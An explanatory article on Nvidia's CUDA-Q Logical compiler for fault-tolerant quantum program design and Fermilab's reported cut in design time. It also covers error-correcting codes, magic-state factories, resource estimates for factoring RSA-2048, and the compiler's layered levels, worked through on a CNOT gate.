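# CUDA-Q Logical and Fermilab's cut in quantum design time from five months to three weeks

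## What did Nvidia and Fermilab announce in September 2026?

On 14 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical, software for designing programs that will run on error-corrected quantum computers. A quantum computer works on qubits, physical systems such as superconducting circuits or single atoms that can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It should solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. These calculations are still long, and today's qubits make too many errors to complete them. An error-corrected, or "fault-tolerant", machine would find and repair errors as it runs, but nobody has yet built one large enough for the applications people design with CUDA-Q Logical.

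Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors* that the announcement came at IEEE Quantum Week, an engineering conference held in Toronto that week. CUDA-Q Logical is a new layer of CUDA-Q, Nvidia's existing open-source platform, which lets a single program in Python or C++ use ordinary processors, graphics chips and quantum processors together. The *cuda quantum* repository on the code-sharing site GitHub carries the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the code. Nvidia also distributes CUDA-Q Logical through GitHub.

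Nvidia's publicity uses the phrase "orchestration layer". *CUDA-Q Logical* (McCaskey, Lietz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's own engineers, more exactly describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that a machine can run. The compiler applies rules that people wrote and is not an AI model. When several building blocks would fit the same place in a design, a fixed rule chooses among them.

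Nvidia (2026) named six users: the US government laboratories Fermilab and Sandia, and the companies Infleqtion, IQM Quantum Computers, QCDesign and Quantum Motion. It also described work by a startup, Iceberg Quantum, on a design for the silicon qubits of another company, Diraq. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work*, also counts IonQ as a user, but Nvidia's announcement mentions IonQ only for a separate project.

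Fermilab researchers used the software to check earlier results and to compare the physical qubits and running time that applications would need with different error-correction schemes and hardware. Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said the work took three weeks and would typically have taken about five months. The five-month figure is an estimate, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't include a timed run of the same job without the software.

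The Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) is the US Department of Energy's particle-physics laboratory near Chicago. It hosts the Superconducting Quantum Materials and Systems Center (SQMS), which dates from 2020. Grassellino directs the centre, and the department renewed it in 2025 with a planned $125 million over five years. Nvidia is one of the centre's 43 partner institutions, according to Fermilab (2025), so Nvidia's customer was already its collaborator. The two have since extended their work together, with IBM (2026) announcing plans with both on 16 November 2026 for a platform that puts Nvidia computers next to IBM quantum processors.

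### Why qubits need error-correcting codes

The state of a qubit is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The sizes of α and β determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1, and their relative phase also carries information. Qubits pick up errors from their surroundings and from imperfect hardware, as Nvidia's *Turn Down the Noise* explains, and even an idle qubit holds its state only for a limited "coherence time". One of SQMS's goals is a coherence time of 10 milliseconds for a common kind of superconducting qubit on a chip. IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk processor runs circuits of up to 7,500 two-qubit operations, but the kind of applications that designers of fault-tolerant computers have in mind can require billions.

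The two basic kinds of error are a bit flip, or X error, which swaps 0 and 1, and a phase flip, or Z error, which reverses the sign of β without changing the probabilities of 0 and 1. A code that can correct both flips on any one of its qubits can correct any error on that qubit, because measuring the code's checks turns a small, continuous disturbance into either no error or one or both flips.

Ordinary computers protect a bit by copying it and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because no process can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. In 1995, the mathematician Peter Shor published a way around these limits, which *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) credits as the first quantum error correction scheme. A quantum error-correcting code spreads the information of one qubit over several, so that no single one of them holds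 it. The protected qubit is called the logical qubit, and the hardware qubits that carry it are called physical qubits.

The three-qubit repetition code is the smallest example. It turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. If noise then flips one of the three qubits, the machine can find it by measuring whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree. For each check, an extra qubit interacts with the two data qubits in turn, and the machine reads only the extra qubit. All three data qubits agree in both 000 and 111, so the results reveal nothing about α and β, and the combination survives. Reading all three data qubits and taking a vote would also find the flipped one but would lose the quantum information, as *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* (2013) points out.

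| What noise flipped | Do qubits 1 and 2 agree? | Do qubits 2 and 3 agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Qubit 1 | No | Yes |
| Qubit 2 | No | No |
| Qubit 3 | Yes | No |

The record of answers is the syndrome. A classical program, the decoder, uses the syndrome to infer a correction, but it can infer the wrong one. If noise flips qubits 1 and 3 together, both checks fail, just as they do when qubit 2 flips alone. If each qubit flips with probability p, the single flip has a probability of about p and the double flip about p². The decoder should therefore assume the single flip, as in the worked example in *Quantum communication and fault-tolerance* (2024), and it then flips qubit 2. In the rare cases where qubits 1 and 3 had flipped instead, this completes the change from 000 to 111, and no later check will catch it.

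The code fails when two or three qubits flip, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 1%, the failure rate is about 0.03%, about thirty times lower than for an unprotected qubit.

Researchers summarise a code with three numbers, n, k and d. It stores k logical qubits in n physical ones, and its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits that errors must affect to change the stored information without being detected. A code of distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. The repetition code has n = 3 and k = 1. Against bit flips alone its distance is 3, since only a flip of all three qubits turns 000 into 111 undetected, so it can correct one flip. But a single phase flip, or Z error, turns α|000⟩ + β|111⟩ into α|000⟩ − β|111⟩, which damages the information without changing the syndrome, because all three qubits still agree. Counting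 all errors, the distance is therefore 1, which is too low for building a quantum computer. Shor's code nests a three-qubit code for bit flips inside a three-qubit code for phase flips, and with nine qubits it reaches a distance of 3 against all errors. *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction with Stabilizer Codes* (2025) builds it up in this way.

Increasing a code's distance takes more physical qubits, which add more possible points of failure, so whether a bigger code helps depends on how good the hardware already is. In the toy example, with flawless checks, the encoded qubit beats the bare one as long as p is below one half. In a real machine, the extra qubits and the operations that measure the checks also fail, so the break-even point, called the threshold, is much lower. *Hardware-Tailored Resource Estimation for Magic-State Distillation on Silicon Spin Qubits* (2026) states that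 raising the distance suppresses logical errors exponentially when the physical error rate is below the threshold. Above it, the code stops suppressing them. McCaskey and colleagues note that a threshold applies to a particular circuit, noise model and decoder, so quoting one for a code by name alone is shorthand.

### Surface codes and qLDPC codes

The surface code is the best-studied code. It places qubits on a flat square grid, and each check involves at most four neighbours, so a chip only needs to connect adjacent qubits. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) puts its threshold at about 1% and ranks it as the leading candidate for near-term machines.

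The surface code's drawback is that it needs many physical qubits. Each patch holds one logical qubit. In the usual compact layout, a patch of distance d uses d² data qubits and another d² − 1 to measure the checks, for a total of 17 physical qubits at distance 3 and 577 at distance 17.

Quantum low-density parity-check codes, or qLDPC codes, can store more logical qubits in the same hardware. "Low density" means that each check touches only a few qubits and each qubit takes part in only a few checks. The surface code also meets this definition, but in practice people use the name for codes whose checks may join qubits that are far apart. One much-studied qLDPC code, with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12, stores twelve logical qubits in 144 data qubits. Twelve surface-code patches of the same distance would need 12 × 144 = 1,728 data qubits.

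The drawback of these codes is that they tend to need complicated connections between qubits, as Nvidia acknowledged when it added tools for them to CUDA-Q. A superconducting chip has fixed wires, and long ones are hard to build, whereas a machine that holds atoms in beams of light can move them to one another. How much the drawback matters therefore depends on the machine, so a code that looks wasteful on one kind of hardware may be a sensible choice on another.

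### Magic states and factories

A quantum computer must operate on logical qubits while they stay encoded, because decoding them would expose them to noise. A gadget is a physical procedure that carries out one logical operation on encoded qubits. Lattice surgery is a common gadget for the surface code. The machine measures new checks along the boundary between two patches, which temporarily joins them, and then returns to the old checks, which separates them. The result of the joint measurement links the two logical qubits, and a few such steps make up a two-qubit gate.

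Codes like the surface code have fairly low-overhead gadgets for a limited set of operations called the Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that uses only Clifford gates and starts from simple states, so a quantum computer restricted to such circuits would offer no advantage. Adding one gate from outside this set makes every quantum computation possible. The usual choice is the T gate, which shifts the phase of |1⟩ by 45 degrees, but the surface code has no direct, low-overhead way to perform it.

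The standard workaround is to prepare the effect of the T gate in advance. The machine puts a separate logical qubit in the state (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2, called a magic state. It links this qubit to the data qubit with Clifford gates and measures one of the two. Depending on the result, it may have to apply a Clifford correction. The data qubit ends up as if a T gate had acted on it. This process uses up the magic state, so a program with a million T gates needs a million magic states. The correction also requires fast decoding, since the next operation may have to wait until the decoder determines the true measurement result.

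Freshly made magic states are too noisy to use in a long program. Distillation turns many poor ones into fewer good ones. The textbook recipe converts fifteen magic states with error rate p into one with an error rate of about 35p³, provided the Clifford gates involved are close to perfect. At p = 0.1%, the output error is about 3.5 in 100 million. The part of the machine that makes magic states is called a factory, and a large program needs several. A well-known design for factoring a 2,048-bit number, which McCaskey and colleagues reconstruct with their compiler, has 28 factory lines running in parallel.

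### Resource estimates

A resource estimate gives the number of physical qubits and the running time that a program would need under stated assumptions. McCaskey and colleagues insist that the same algorithm's requirements depend on the architecture and its error rates and timings.

A simplified calculation shows how much they matter. A program that keeps 100 logical qubits alive for a million rounds of checks has 100 million chances for a logical error. For the whole run to fail at most 1% of the time, the logical error rate must be about 1 in 10 billion per qubit per round. By a common rule of thumb, the surface code's logical error rate is about 0.1 × (p/p*)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p* is the threshold.

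With a threshold of 1% and a hardware error rate of 0.1%, the rule gives a distance of 17. Each logical qubit then takes 577 physical qubits, so the program needs 57,700. If the error rate doubles to 0.2%, the distance rises to 25, each logical qubit takes 1,249 physical qubits, and the total more than doubles to 124,900. At one microsecond per round, a speed designers often assume for superconducting qubits, either version runs for about a second.

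The sum omits magic state factories, space for moving logical qubits, and delays while operations wait for magic states or the decoder. Including these means deciding how many factories to build, where to put them and which operations can overlap, and each decision changes the totals. Engineers therefore choose the algorithm, the error-correcting code and the hardware together, which they call codesign.

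### Compilers and lowerings

An ordinary compiler translates a program written in a language such as C++ into instructions for one type of processor. It works in stages, and between stages it holds the program in an intermediate representation, which is more detailed than the source text and less tied to the hardware than the final instructions. A step that translates a program into a more detailed form while keeping its meaning is called a lowering.

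At the top level, for example, a program might contain only an instruction to apply a T gate to a certain logical qubit. One lowering might specify that the gate needs a magic state and where that state comes from. Another might choose the surface code, and with it the gadget that joins the magic state to the data. A third might replace the gadget with a timetable of preparations, interactions and measurements on numbered physical qubits. The computation is the same throughout. CUDA-Q Logical divides this path into five levels, P0 to P4, from the abstract program to real-time control of the machine.

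The top level does not specify a code or hardware, so researchers can compile the same program for a different code or machine, which is called retargeting, and count the qubits and time each compiled version needs. Because the program stays the same, differences between the counts come from the design choices. The counts still depend on the quality of the inputs. McCaskey and colleagues warn that a lowering may be correct without being the most efficient one available, and that a complete schedule of physical operations can still be a poor model of how real hardware performs.

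## Why can designing a fault-tolerant application take months?

The choices in a fault-tolerant design depend on one another. A program that runs longer needs stronger error correction, which slows each operation and makes the program run longer still. Designers therefore repeat the calculation several times for each combination of algorithm, error-correcting code and hardware, and start again when an assumption changes. Much of this work has relied on separate tools that researchers have to connect themselves.

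### The codesign loop

One pass through the calculation has five steps:

1. The algorithm sets the number of logical qubits and operations.
2. Those numbers set the tolerable error rate, meaning how rarely a logical qubit may fail in one round of checks.
3. The tolerable error rate and the hardware's own error rate set the code distance.
4. The distance sets the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. It also affects the speed, because a lattice surgery step on the surface code usually takes about d rounds of checks. The time per round, called the cycle time, depends on the hardware.
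5. The speed sets how quickly the program uses magic states, and so how many factories it can keep busy. Factories take up qubits, but with too few of them the program has to wait.

The last step gives the running time, which determines how many rounds the logical qubits must survive. That changes the tolerable error rate in step 2, so the designer repeats the steps until the values are consistent.

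Suppose a program keeps 1,000 logical qubits alive for ten million rounds and may fail at most 1% of the time. Its logical error rate must then be no more than 10⁻¹² per qubit per round. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, this rate is 0.1 × (p/p*)^((d+1)/2), and the threshold p* is again 1%. If the hardware's error rate p is 0.1%, then p/p* is one tenth, and raising the distance by two makes logical errors ten times rarer. Getting from 0.1 to 10⁻¹² takes eleven factors of one tenth, so (d+1)/2 is 11 and the distance is 21. If p is 0.01% instead, p/p* is one hundredth. Five factors of one hundredth give 10⁻¹¹, which is too high, and six give 10⁻¹³, so the distance is 11.

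*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) converts distance d into qubits by allowing 2(d+1)² physical qubits per logical qubit. That is slightly more than the 2d² − 1 in the bare patch and leaves some room between neighbouring patches.

| | Hardware error rate 0.1% | Hardware error rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Code distance | 21 | 11 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | 968 | 288 |
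| Physical qubits for 1,000 logical qubits | 968,000 | 288,000 |

On the better hardware, a lattice surgery step also takes about 11 rounds instead of 21, so a program made up mostly of such steps finishes in about half as many rounds. The tolerable error rate then rises to about 2 × 10⁻¹². A distance of 9 would give an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is still too high, so the distance stays at 11 and the designer can stop adjusting it.

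Like the earlier calculation, this one leaves out factories and routing space, the spare patches through which distant logical qubits interact. It also uses a single error rate for the hardware. In *Partially Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Megaquop Applications*, Chung, Kavaki and colleagues (2026) list separate rates for a superconducting processor they consider a promising near-term goal: 0.05% for a two-qubit gate, 0.5% for a measurement and 1% for preparing a qubit. A designer has to simulate the code's circuits with all of these rates to find out how quickly logical errors fall as the code distance increases.

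The number of factories has a large effect on the running time. Gidney and Ekerå studied RSA-2048, an encryption scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. With a single factory, their design needs 16 million physical qubits and six days. With 14 factories, it needs 19 million qubits and about nine hours. Doubling the factories to 28 and using a more parallel method of addition raises the total to 20 million qubits but saves only about another hour. By that point the limit is the reaction time, which is how long the classical control system takes to process a measurement and choose the next operation.

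The best type of design can also change with the length of the program. Chung and colleagues compared designs that correct all errors with a scheme that skips distillation, accepts some error in the special states it prepares, and compensates with extra runs. The programs they considered contain many rotations by small angles. Below roughly 100,000 rotations, full correction needs much smaller factories because a newer method called cultivation grows a good magic state inside a small patch. Between about 100,000 and a million rotations, the scheme without distillation does better. Beyond a million, the extra runs make it impractical. A designer who shortens the algorithm may therefore have to reconsider the whole machine.

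### One pass in a published design

A more recent paper, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025), goes through the loop with real numbers. It starts with a provisional estimate that each run will take about 12 hours and use fewer than 1,600 logical qubits. At one microsecond per round, this gives about 6.9 × 10¹³ chances for a logical error. With a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per qubit per round, about 93% of runs would finish without one.

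Gidney takes the required distance, 25, from projections for the surface code under a standard noise model. The rule of thumb would have given a distance of 27 and patches about 16% larger, so even the result of this step depends on the designer's method.

At distance 25, a logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits. Only 131 of the program's logical qubits are busy enough to need patches of this kind. The other 1,280 are mostly idle, so Gidney stores them in a denser arrangement that takes 430 physical qubits per logical qubit. Additional checks across many patches allow each patch to be smaller. A separate computation area with six factories takes another 170,352 physical qubits. The total is 897,864, about 60% of which is idle storage.

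Gidney then calculates the running time. Each factory produces a magic state every 150 rounds, so six together produce one every 25 microseconds, which is also how long a lattice surgery step takes at this distance. At that rate, two of the program's three basic operations, additions and table lookups, take up to 2 milliseconds each, and the third takes up to 1 millisecond. Multiplying these times by the number of times each operation occurs gives 12.07 hours per run, which agrees with the provisional 12 hours. If the result had been 40 hours, Gidney would have had to accept more failed runs or choose a lower error rate and redo the layout. Factoring one number takes about nine successful runs on average, or just under five days including failed runs.

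Before any of this, Gidney had to choose the algorithm's settings, such as the length of the prime numbers used in the arithmetic and the size of each lookup table. A computer search covered up to about 900,000 combinations of six settings. It counted only logical qubits and Toffoli gates, three-qubit gates that arithmetic relies on heavily and that need magic states. Gidney worked out the physical layout afterwards, for one selected combination.

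### Four estimates for breaking RSA-2048

Factoring RSA-2048 is a common benchmark for quantum computer designs, and estimates for it show how much design choices can change the number of qubits needed. Published estimates have fallen from about 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to between 11,000 and 14,000 in 2026. All four estimates below assume a hardware error rate of about 0.1%, but they differ in other assumptions and in running time.

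The 2019 and 2025 designs both assume a flat grid with connections only between neighbours, a cycle time of one microsecond and a reaction time of ten microseconds, so the reduction from 20 million qubits to under a million does not come from better hardware. Gidney's approximate arithmetic needs about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with about 6,200 in 2019, and denser storage and cultivated magic states save more space. The smaller design takes five days instead of eight hours because it runs more than twice as many Toffoli gates with far fewer factories.

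Gidney saw no way to cut the total by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. Nine months later, Webster, Berent and colleagues at Iceberg Quantum did so in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) by dropping the assumption that qubits connect only to their neighbours. They kept the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time. Their qLDPC code stores 16 logical qubits in 510 data qubits. With its check qubits and the equipment for measuring logical qubits, a block takes 1,620 physical qubits, or about 100 per logical qubit, compared with 1,352 in Gidney's ordinary patches. The smallest version of the design needs 94,000 physical qubits and takes a month. The fairest comparison with the 2019 design is a larger version that takes the same eight hours but uses one million qubits instead of 20 million.

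The Pinnacle total depends heavily on the cycle time. At one millisecond per round, a speed more typical of trapped ions and atoms, finishing in a month takes 9.5 million qubits, a hundred times as many. Webster and colleagues simulated errors with a decoder that searches for the most likely explanation of each syndrome, but they left developing a decoder fast enough for a real machine to later work. If a fast decoder makes more mistakes, the design may need a larger code. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) has since simplified the required connections with gadgets in which no physical qubit needs permanent links to more than eight others.

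The lowest total comes from Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the company Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* describes their design for a machine with movable atoms. Because any two atoms can be brought together, the machine can use very dense codes. One code stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, with a distance of up to 24. Surface-code patches of distance 24 would need about 850,000 data qubits to store the same number of logical qubits.

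The 10,000 in the title is for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which takes fewer operations than breaking RSA-2048. The smallest design for that problem has 9,739 qubits. For RSA-2048, the smallest has 11,033, and a somewhat faster one has 13,255. Both RSA-2048 designs are very slow, because they perform Toffoli gates one after another and each round takes a millisecond. Cain and colleagues estimate that the faster design needs about 133 rounds per Toffoli gate, so the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's program would take about 27 years. A version with about 102,000 qubits could finish in 97 days by performing many gates at once, but the researchers call this estimate preliminary.

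| Design | Physical qubits | Running time | Time per round | Code and connections | Qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond | Surface code, neighbours only | 5.9 million |
| Gidney | 0.9 million | 5 days | 1 microsecond | Surface code, neighbours only | 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues | 94,000 | 1 month | 1 microsecond | qLDPC code, links across a block | 2.8 million |
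| Cain and colleagues, parallel | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | qLDPC codes, movable atoms | 9.9 million |
| Cain and colleagues, 13,255 qubits | 13,255 | About 27 years | 1 millisecond | qLDPC codes, movable atoms | 133 million |

The last column multiplies the number of qubits by the running time in days. The designs differ much less in this product than in their qubit totals, and the one with the fewest qubits has by far the highest product. Much of the fall in published qubit totals since 2019 comes from accepting longer runs. This trade is reasonable if qubits are the scarce resource, but a qubit total is of little use for judging a design without the running time.

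Other problems besides factoring show this kind of spread. In *Compiling the 2D Fermi-Hubbard ground-state energy estimation algorithm*, Apel, Caesura and colleagues at the company PsiQuantum (2026) studied a standard model of interacting electrons on a grid. Resource estimates usually multiply the number of T gates by the number of logical qubits, including idle ones. The team considered a machine with some long-range connections, on which idle qubits add much less to the total. For a grid of 20 by 20 sites, counting only active operations reduced the estimate by a factor of 12.1. Rewriting the program to suit this machine reduced it by another factor of 3.9. The earlier program had kept T gates to a minimum, which was no longer the best goal on the new machine, so the change of hardware led back to the first step of the loop.

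### Tools that researchers join by hand

Different programs cover different parts of the loop. Qualtran, a Python library from Google, represents an algorithm as nested blocks and counts its gates and logical qubits. In 2022, Beverland and colleagues at Microsoft published a layered estimator that uses such counts, along with assumptions about the hardware and the code, to calculate the code distance, the number of factories and the total number of physical qubits. Lattice-surgery compilers arrange surface-code patches on a grid and schedule their joins and separations. Stim, a simulator by Gidney, runs noisy error-correction circuits very quickly and produces the data that researchers use to test decoders and measure logical error rates.

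Each tool produces output in its own form, so a research group that wants a complete design has to translate between them by hand. According to McCaskey and colleagues, this discards assumptions and the record of where each number came from. Without that information, it is hard to check a result or tell which design choice caused a difference between two totals.

A gate count, for example, shows how many magic states a program needs but not when it needs them. Two programs with the same count may need very different numbers of factories if one uses its magic states evenly and the other uses them in bursts. An estimator that receives only the count has to assume a pattern of use.

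Different conventions for counting qubits cause similar trouble. At distance 25, a bare surface-code patch has 1,249 physical qubits, while the formula with a margin gives 1,352. Webster and colleagues count one check qubit for every data qubit in a code block. Cain and colleagues count about half as many, since their machine measures the X and Z checks in turn and can reuse the same atoms. Each convention suits its own design, but researchers can't compare the resulting totals directly.

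In *Fault-tolerant resource estimation using graph-state compilation on a modular superconducting architecture*, Saadatmand, Wilson and colleagues (2024) also criticise estimates that scale everything up from a count of T gates. They say these estimates usually lack detail about the processor's layout and a robust way to choose the distance, and that they overstate the upper limits on qubits and time. Their tool, developed with the hardware company Rigetti, compiles the program instead. Useful programs can have tens of millions of gates, too many to compile in one piece, so the tool cuts the program into slices. It passes each slice through two outside programs, Jabalizer and then Substrate Scheduler, and combines the results into an approximate total. This gives more detail than a gate count, but a group may have to write and test a lot of connecting software before it gets its first estimate.

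Some products already combine several steps. 1QBit's *Quantum Resource Estimation (QRE)* page describes a service within TopQAD, the company's design software. Users supply a circuit, hardware specifications and an error budget, the largest total error they will accept. One component compiles the circuit into lattice surgery operations, another converts the hardware specifications into logical error rates, and a third chooses the layout, distances and factories. The service reports a range of designs that trade qubits against time and shows how much each part of the machine contributes to the error. Chung and colleagues used TopQAD for the fully corrected designs in their comparison.

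The service connects these steps for its users, but it also makes some choices for them. Its preset noise models assume the surface code and a particular decoder, so a group that wants to compare the surface code with a new qLDPC code would need another tool. For some procedures, including distillation, 1QBit currently substitutes the performance of qubits in storage.

### A rival framework

Patil, Chen and colleagues completed *A Platform-aware Compilation Framework for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computation* on 9 September 2026, five days before Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical, which addresses the same general problem. They observe that existing compilers typically commit to one type of machine. Moving a program to another machine then gives a poor result, because the compiler has already arranged the operations around the first machine's connections.

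Their framework starts from one logical circuit and compiles it separately for three types of hardware:

- If qubits connect only to their neighbours, as in most superconducting chips, the compiler rewrites the circuit as a series of joint measurements and carries them out by lattice surgery.
- If each qubit also has a few long-range links, as in some photonic designs, it uses the links to avoid paying for idle qubits and long routes.
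- If almost any two patches can interact, as with movable atoms, it applies many logical gates directly, qubit by qubit, which can take a single round instead of d rounds.

The team tried the framework on a calculation of the energies of a small molecule, trimethylenemethane. The calculation needs roughly 10,000 physical qubits. It takes up to about a tenth of a second on superconducting or photonic hardware and about 100 seconds on atoms, mainly because atoms have longer cycle times. A model of electrons on a 10 by 10 grid needs about 100,000 to a million qubits in total.

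Patil and colleagues and Nvidia's engineers both want to compare machines without rewriting the application. The Copenhagen and Bristol framework changes the compilation method to suit the hardware. Its published results all use the surface code, although the researchers expect it could support other codes. CUDA-Q Logical also lets the user change the error-correcting code, and it can carry the design further, down to real-time control.

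## How does CUDA-Q Logical turn a program into a machine design?

CUDA-Q Logical starts from a program that specifies no error-correcting code or hardware, and adds these decisions over five levels, P0 to P4. P0 holds the original program. P1 places its logical qubits on an abstract machine, P2 chooses the code and the gadgets, P3 assigns physical qubits and times, and P4 connects the schedule to the computers that decode errors while the machine runs. At each step, the compiler checks that the more detailed version meets the rules of its level and still matches the version above. If it can't find a valid next step, it stops and reports what is missing.

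Users can stop at P0 if they only want to count logical operations, or at P2 if they want to study how errors behave in a code. McCaskey and colleagues built the levels on MLIR, an open-source framework for compilers that need several intermediate representations.

A single logical gate can show what each level adds. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, flips a target qubit only if a control qubit is 1. One of the Nvidia team's test programs prepares two logical qubits, applies a CNOT and measures both.

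### P0: what the program must do

At P0 a program consists of ideal operations on logical qubits and the loops and conditions that control them. The test program has two preparations, a CNOT and two measurements. It doesn't specify whether the machine will perform the CNOT directly, by surgery on the code or with the help of another qubit, so researchers can retarget it.

The compiler treats each logical qubit as a value that the program can use only once. A CNOT gate takes in the current values of the control and the target and returns two new ones, which the next operation must use. A measurement that destroys the qubit returns only a classical result. No process can copy an unknown quantum state, so a program that uses the same value twice cannot be carried out. The compiler catches this mistake before anyone has chosen an error-correcting code, much as an ordinary compiler catches an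 undefined variable.

Programmers can write P0 programs in Python or import them from CUDA-Q. The importer accepts only some CUDA-Q programs. Rotations must have fixed angles, loops must repeat a fixed number of times, and a condition that depends on a measurement can't contain another such condition. This excludes algorithms that calculate their next rotation angle from an earlier measurement. The importer rejects anything it can't translate instead of approximating it.

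Useful programs contain billions of operations, so P0 stores the body of a loop once, together with the number of repetitions. The team's version of the 2019 design for breaking RSA-2048 repeats a table lookup and an addition 505,965 times, which the compiler stores as a single loop. To count the Toffoli gates, the compiler multiplies the 5,333 in the loop's body by the number of repetitions, which gives about 2.7 billion. Saadatmand and colleagues handled such large programs by cutting them into slices. Storing loops this way avoids the cutting, but it helps only when a program repeats itself, as most large quantum algorithms do.

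### P1: a machine made of logical qubits

P1 places the program on what McCaskey and colleagues call a logical virtual machine. It is "virtual" in the sense that many different codes, layouts and control systems could implement it. A user builds one from three kinds of parts:

- A region is a pool of places for logical qubits. Compute regions allow active operations, memory regions mainly store qubits, and a specialised region might offer only measurement.
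- A stream supplies a resource such as magic states. Its description covers the kind of state, its availability and how many can wait in a buffer, but not how the machine makes them.
- A channel connects regions and streams. It sets out which transfers and interactions they allow, and it can limit their direction and how many happen at once.

The compiler put both qubits of the CNOT program in one compute region. Its standard method takes the first region that supports the required operations and the first free place in that region. This is quick and always gives the same result, but it doesn't search for the best arrangement. Users can set some placements themselves. The design also allows for more advanced placement methods, whose results would have to pass the same checks.

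Under those checks, two logical qubits can't occupy the same place at the same time. A place becomes free only when its previous qubit has left it under every path the program could take. Each region and channel must also support the operations the program needs from it.

At this point nobody has chosen a code, so a place in a region doesn't correspond to a particular number of physical qubits. It doesn't correspond to a surface-code patch either, since P2 may later put twenty logical qubits into one block of a denser code. A channel likewise permits a transfer without fixing its physical route or duration.

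Keeping the abstract machine as a separate level makes failures easier to diagnose. Suppose a program needs 600 logical qubits and the abstract machine has room for 500. Compilation fails at P1, and changing the error-correcting code won't help, because the machine needs more places. If the program fits but the chosen code has no gadget for one of its gates, compilation fails at P2, and the researcher has to find a gadget or try another code. A group can also describe the abstract machine once and then try several codes with it.

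### P2: codes, gadgets and the CNOT

P2 chooses a code for each region and a gadget for each operation. For the CNOT, the team used a distance-8 qLDPC code that stores 20 logical qubits in 100 physical ones. Researchers had built the code and its gadgets outside the compiler and supplied them to it as data.

P2 also settles details that the choice of code leaves open. One code can have several valid sets of checks, some with deliberate redundancy, so the designer has to specify which set the machine will measure. The logical qubits in a block also need names, or "ports", so that gadgets can refer to them. Protocols combine several gadgets with rules for repeating them. A protocol for making magic states, for instance, can include instructions to try again after a failed attempt.

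The compiler finds the gadgets that perform the required operation on the chosen code and discards any that the machine can't support. If several remain, it applies the user's objective and then a fixed tie-break, and records the choice. If none rem
ain, compilation stops.

In the CNOT program, the control is in port 0 of the block and the target is in port 1. The supplied method performs the gate through four measurements and borrows a third logical qubit, in port 19, to link the other two. If the program already uses port 19, the compiler rejects the method. A program that fills all 20 ports would therefore need another way to perform a CNOT.

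The method uses Z measurements, which distinguish 0 from 1, and X measurements, which distinguish the equal combinations |0⟩ + |1⟩ and |0⟩ − |1⟩. A joint Z measurement on two qubits shows only whether they agree, like a check in the repetition code, and a joint X measurement does the same for the two combinations. In the table, a result of 0 for a joint measurement means that the qubits agree. For a single qubit, it means that the qubit is in state 0 after a Z measurement or |0⟩ + |1⟩ after an X measurement.

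| Measurement | What it does | Extra qubits in the enlarged code | Correction if the result is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on the borrowed qubit | Puts it in an equal combination of 0 and 1 | 10 | Phase flip on the borrowed qubit |
| Joint Z on the control and the borrowed qubit | Makes the borrowed qubit match the control or be its opposite | 40 | Bit flip on the target |
| Joint X on the borrowed qubit and the target | Links the two while preserving whether they agree | 38 | Phase flip on the control |
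| Z on the borrowed qubit | Reads it and frees it for later use | 10 | Bit flip on the target |

Suppose the control is 1 and the target is 0, so the gate should turn the target into 1. If the joint Z measurement gives 0, the borrowed qubit matches the control, so the borrowed qubit and the target hold 1 and 0. The joint X measurement turns this into a combination of "1 and 0" and "0 and 1", so the two still differ. If the last measurement gives 0 for the borrowed qubit, the target must be 1, as intended. If it gives 1, the target is 0, and the bit flip in the table's last row changes it to 1.

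When both measurements that can require a bit flip give 1, the two flips cancel and the target needs no correction. When the control is in a combination of 0 and 1, a result of 1 in the joint X measurement reverses the relative sign of the two parts, and the phase flip on the control restores it. None of the four results reveals whether the control was 0 or 1, so the combination survives the gate.

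The machine makes each of these measurements by surgery on the code. To compare the control with the borrowed qubit, it attaches 40 extra qubits to the block and measures a new set of checks. This creates a temporary 140-qubit code whose checks determine whether the two logical qubits agree. The temporary code stores 19 logical qubits instead of 20 because the measurement fixes one quantity that was previously free. The machine then detaches the extra qubits and returns to the original code. All four temporary codes keep the distance of 8, but this distance doesn't account for faults that spread while the circuit is running.

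The code's symmetry makes these gadgets reusable. Two designs cover X and Z measurements on any of the 20 logical qubits, and another two cover joint X and joint Z measurements on any of the 190 pairs. Before using a supplied gadget, the compiler verifies that the gadget's description is consistent and that its new checks measure the right logical qubits. A further test in the research version of the software determines whether the gadget performs the operation its author declared.

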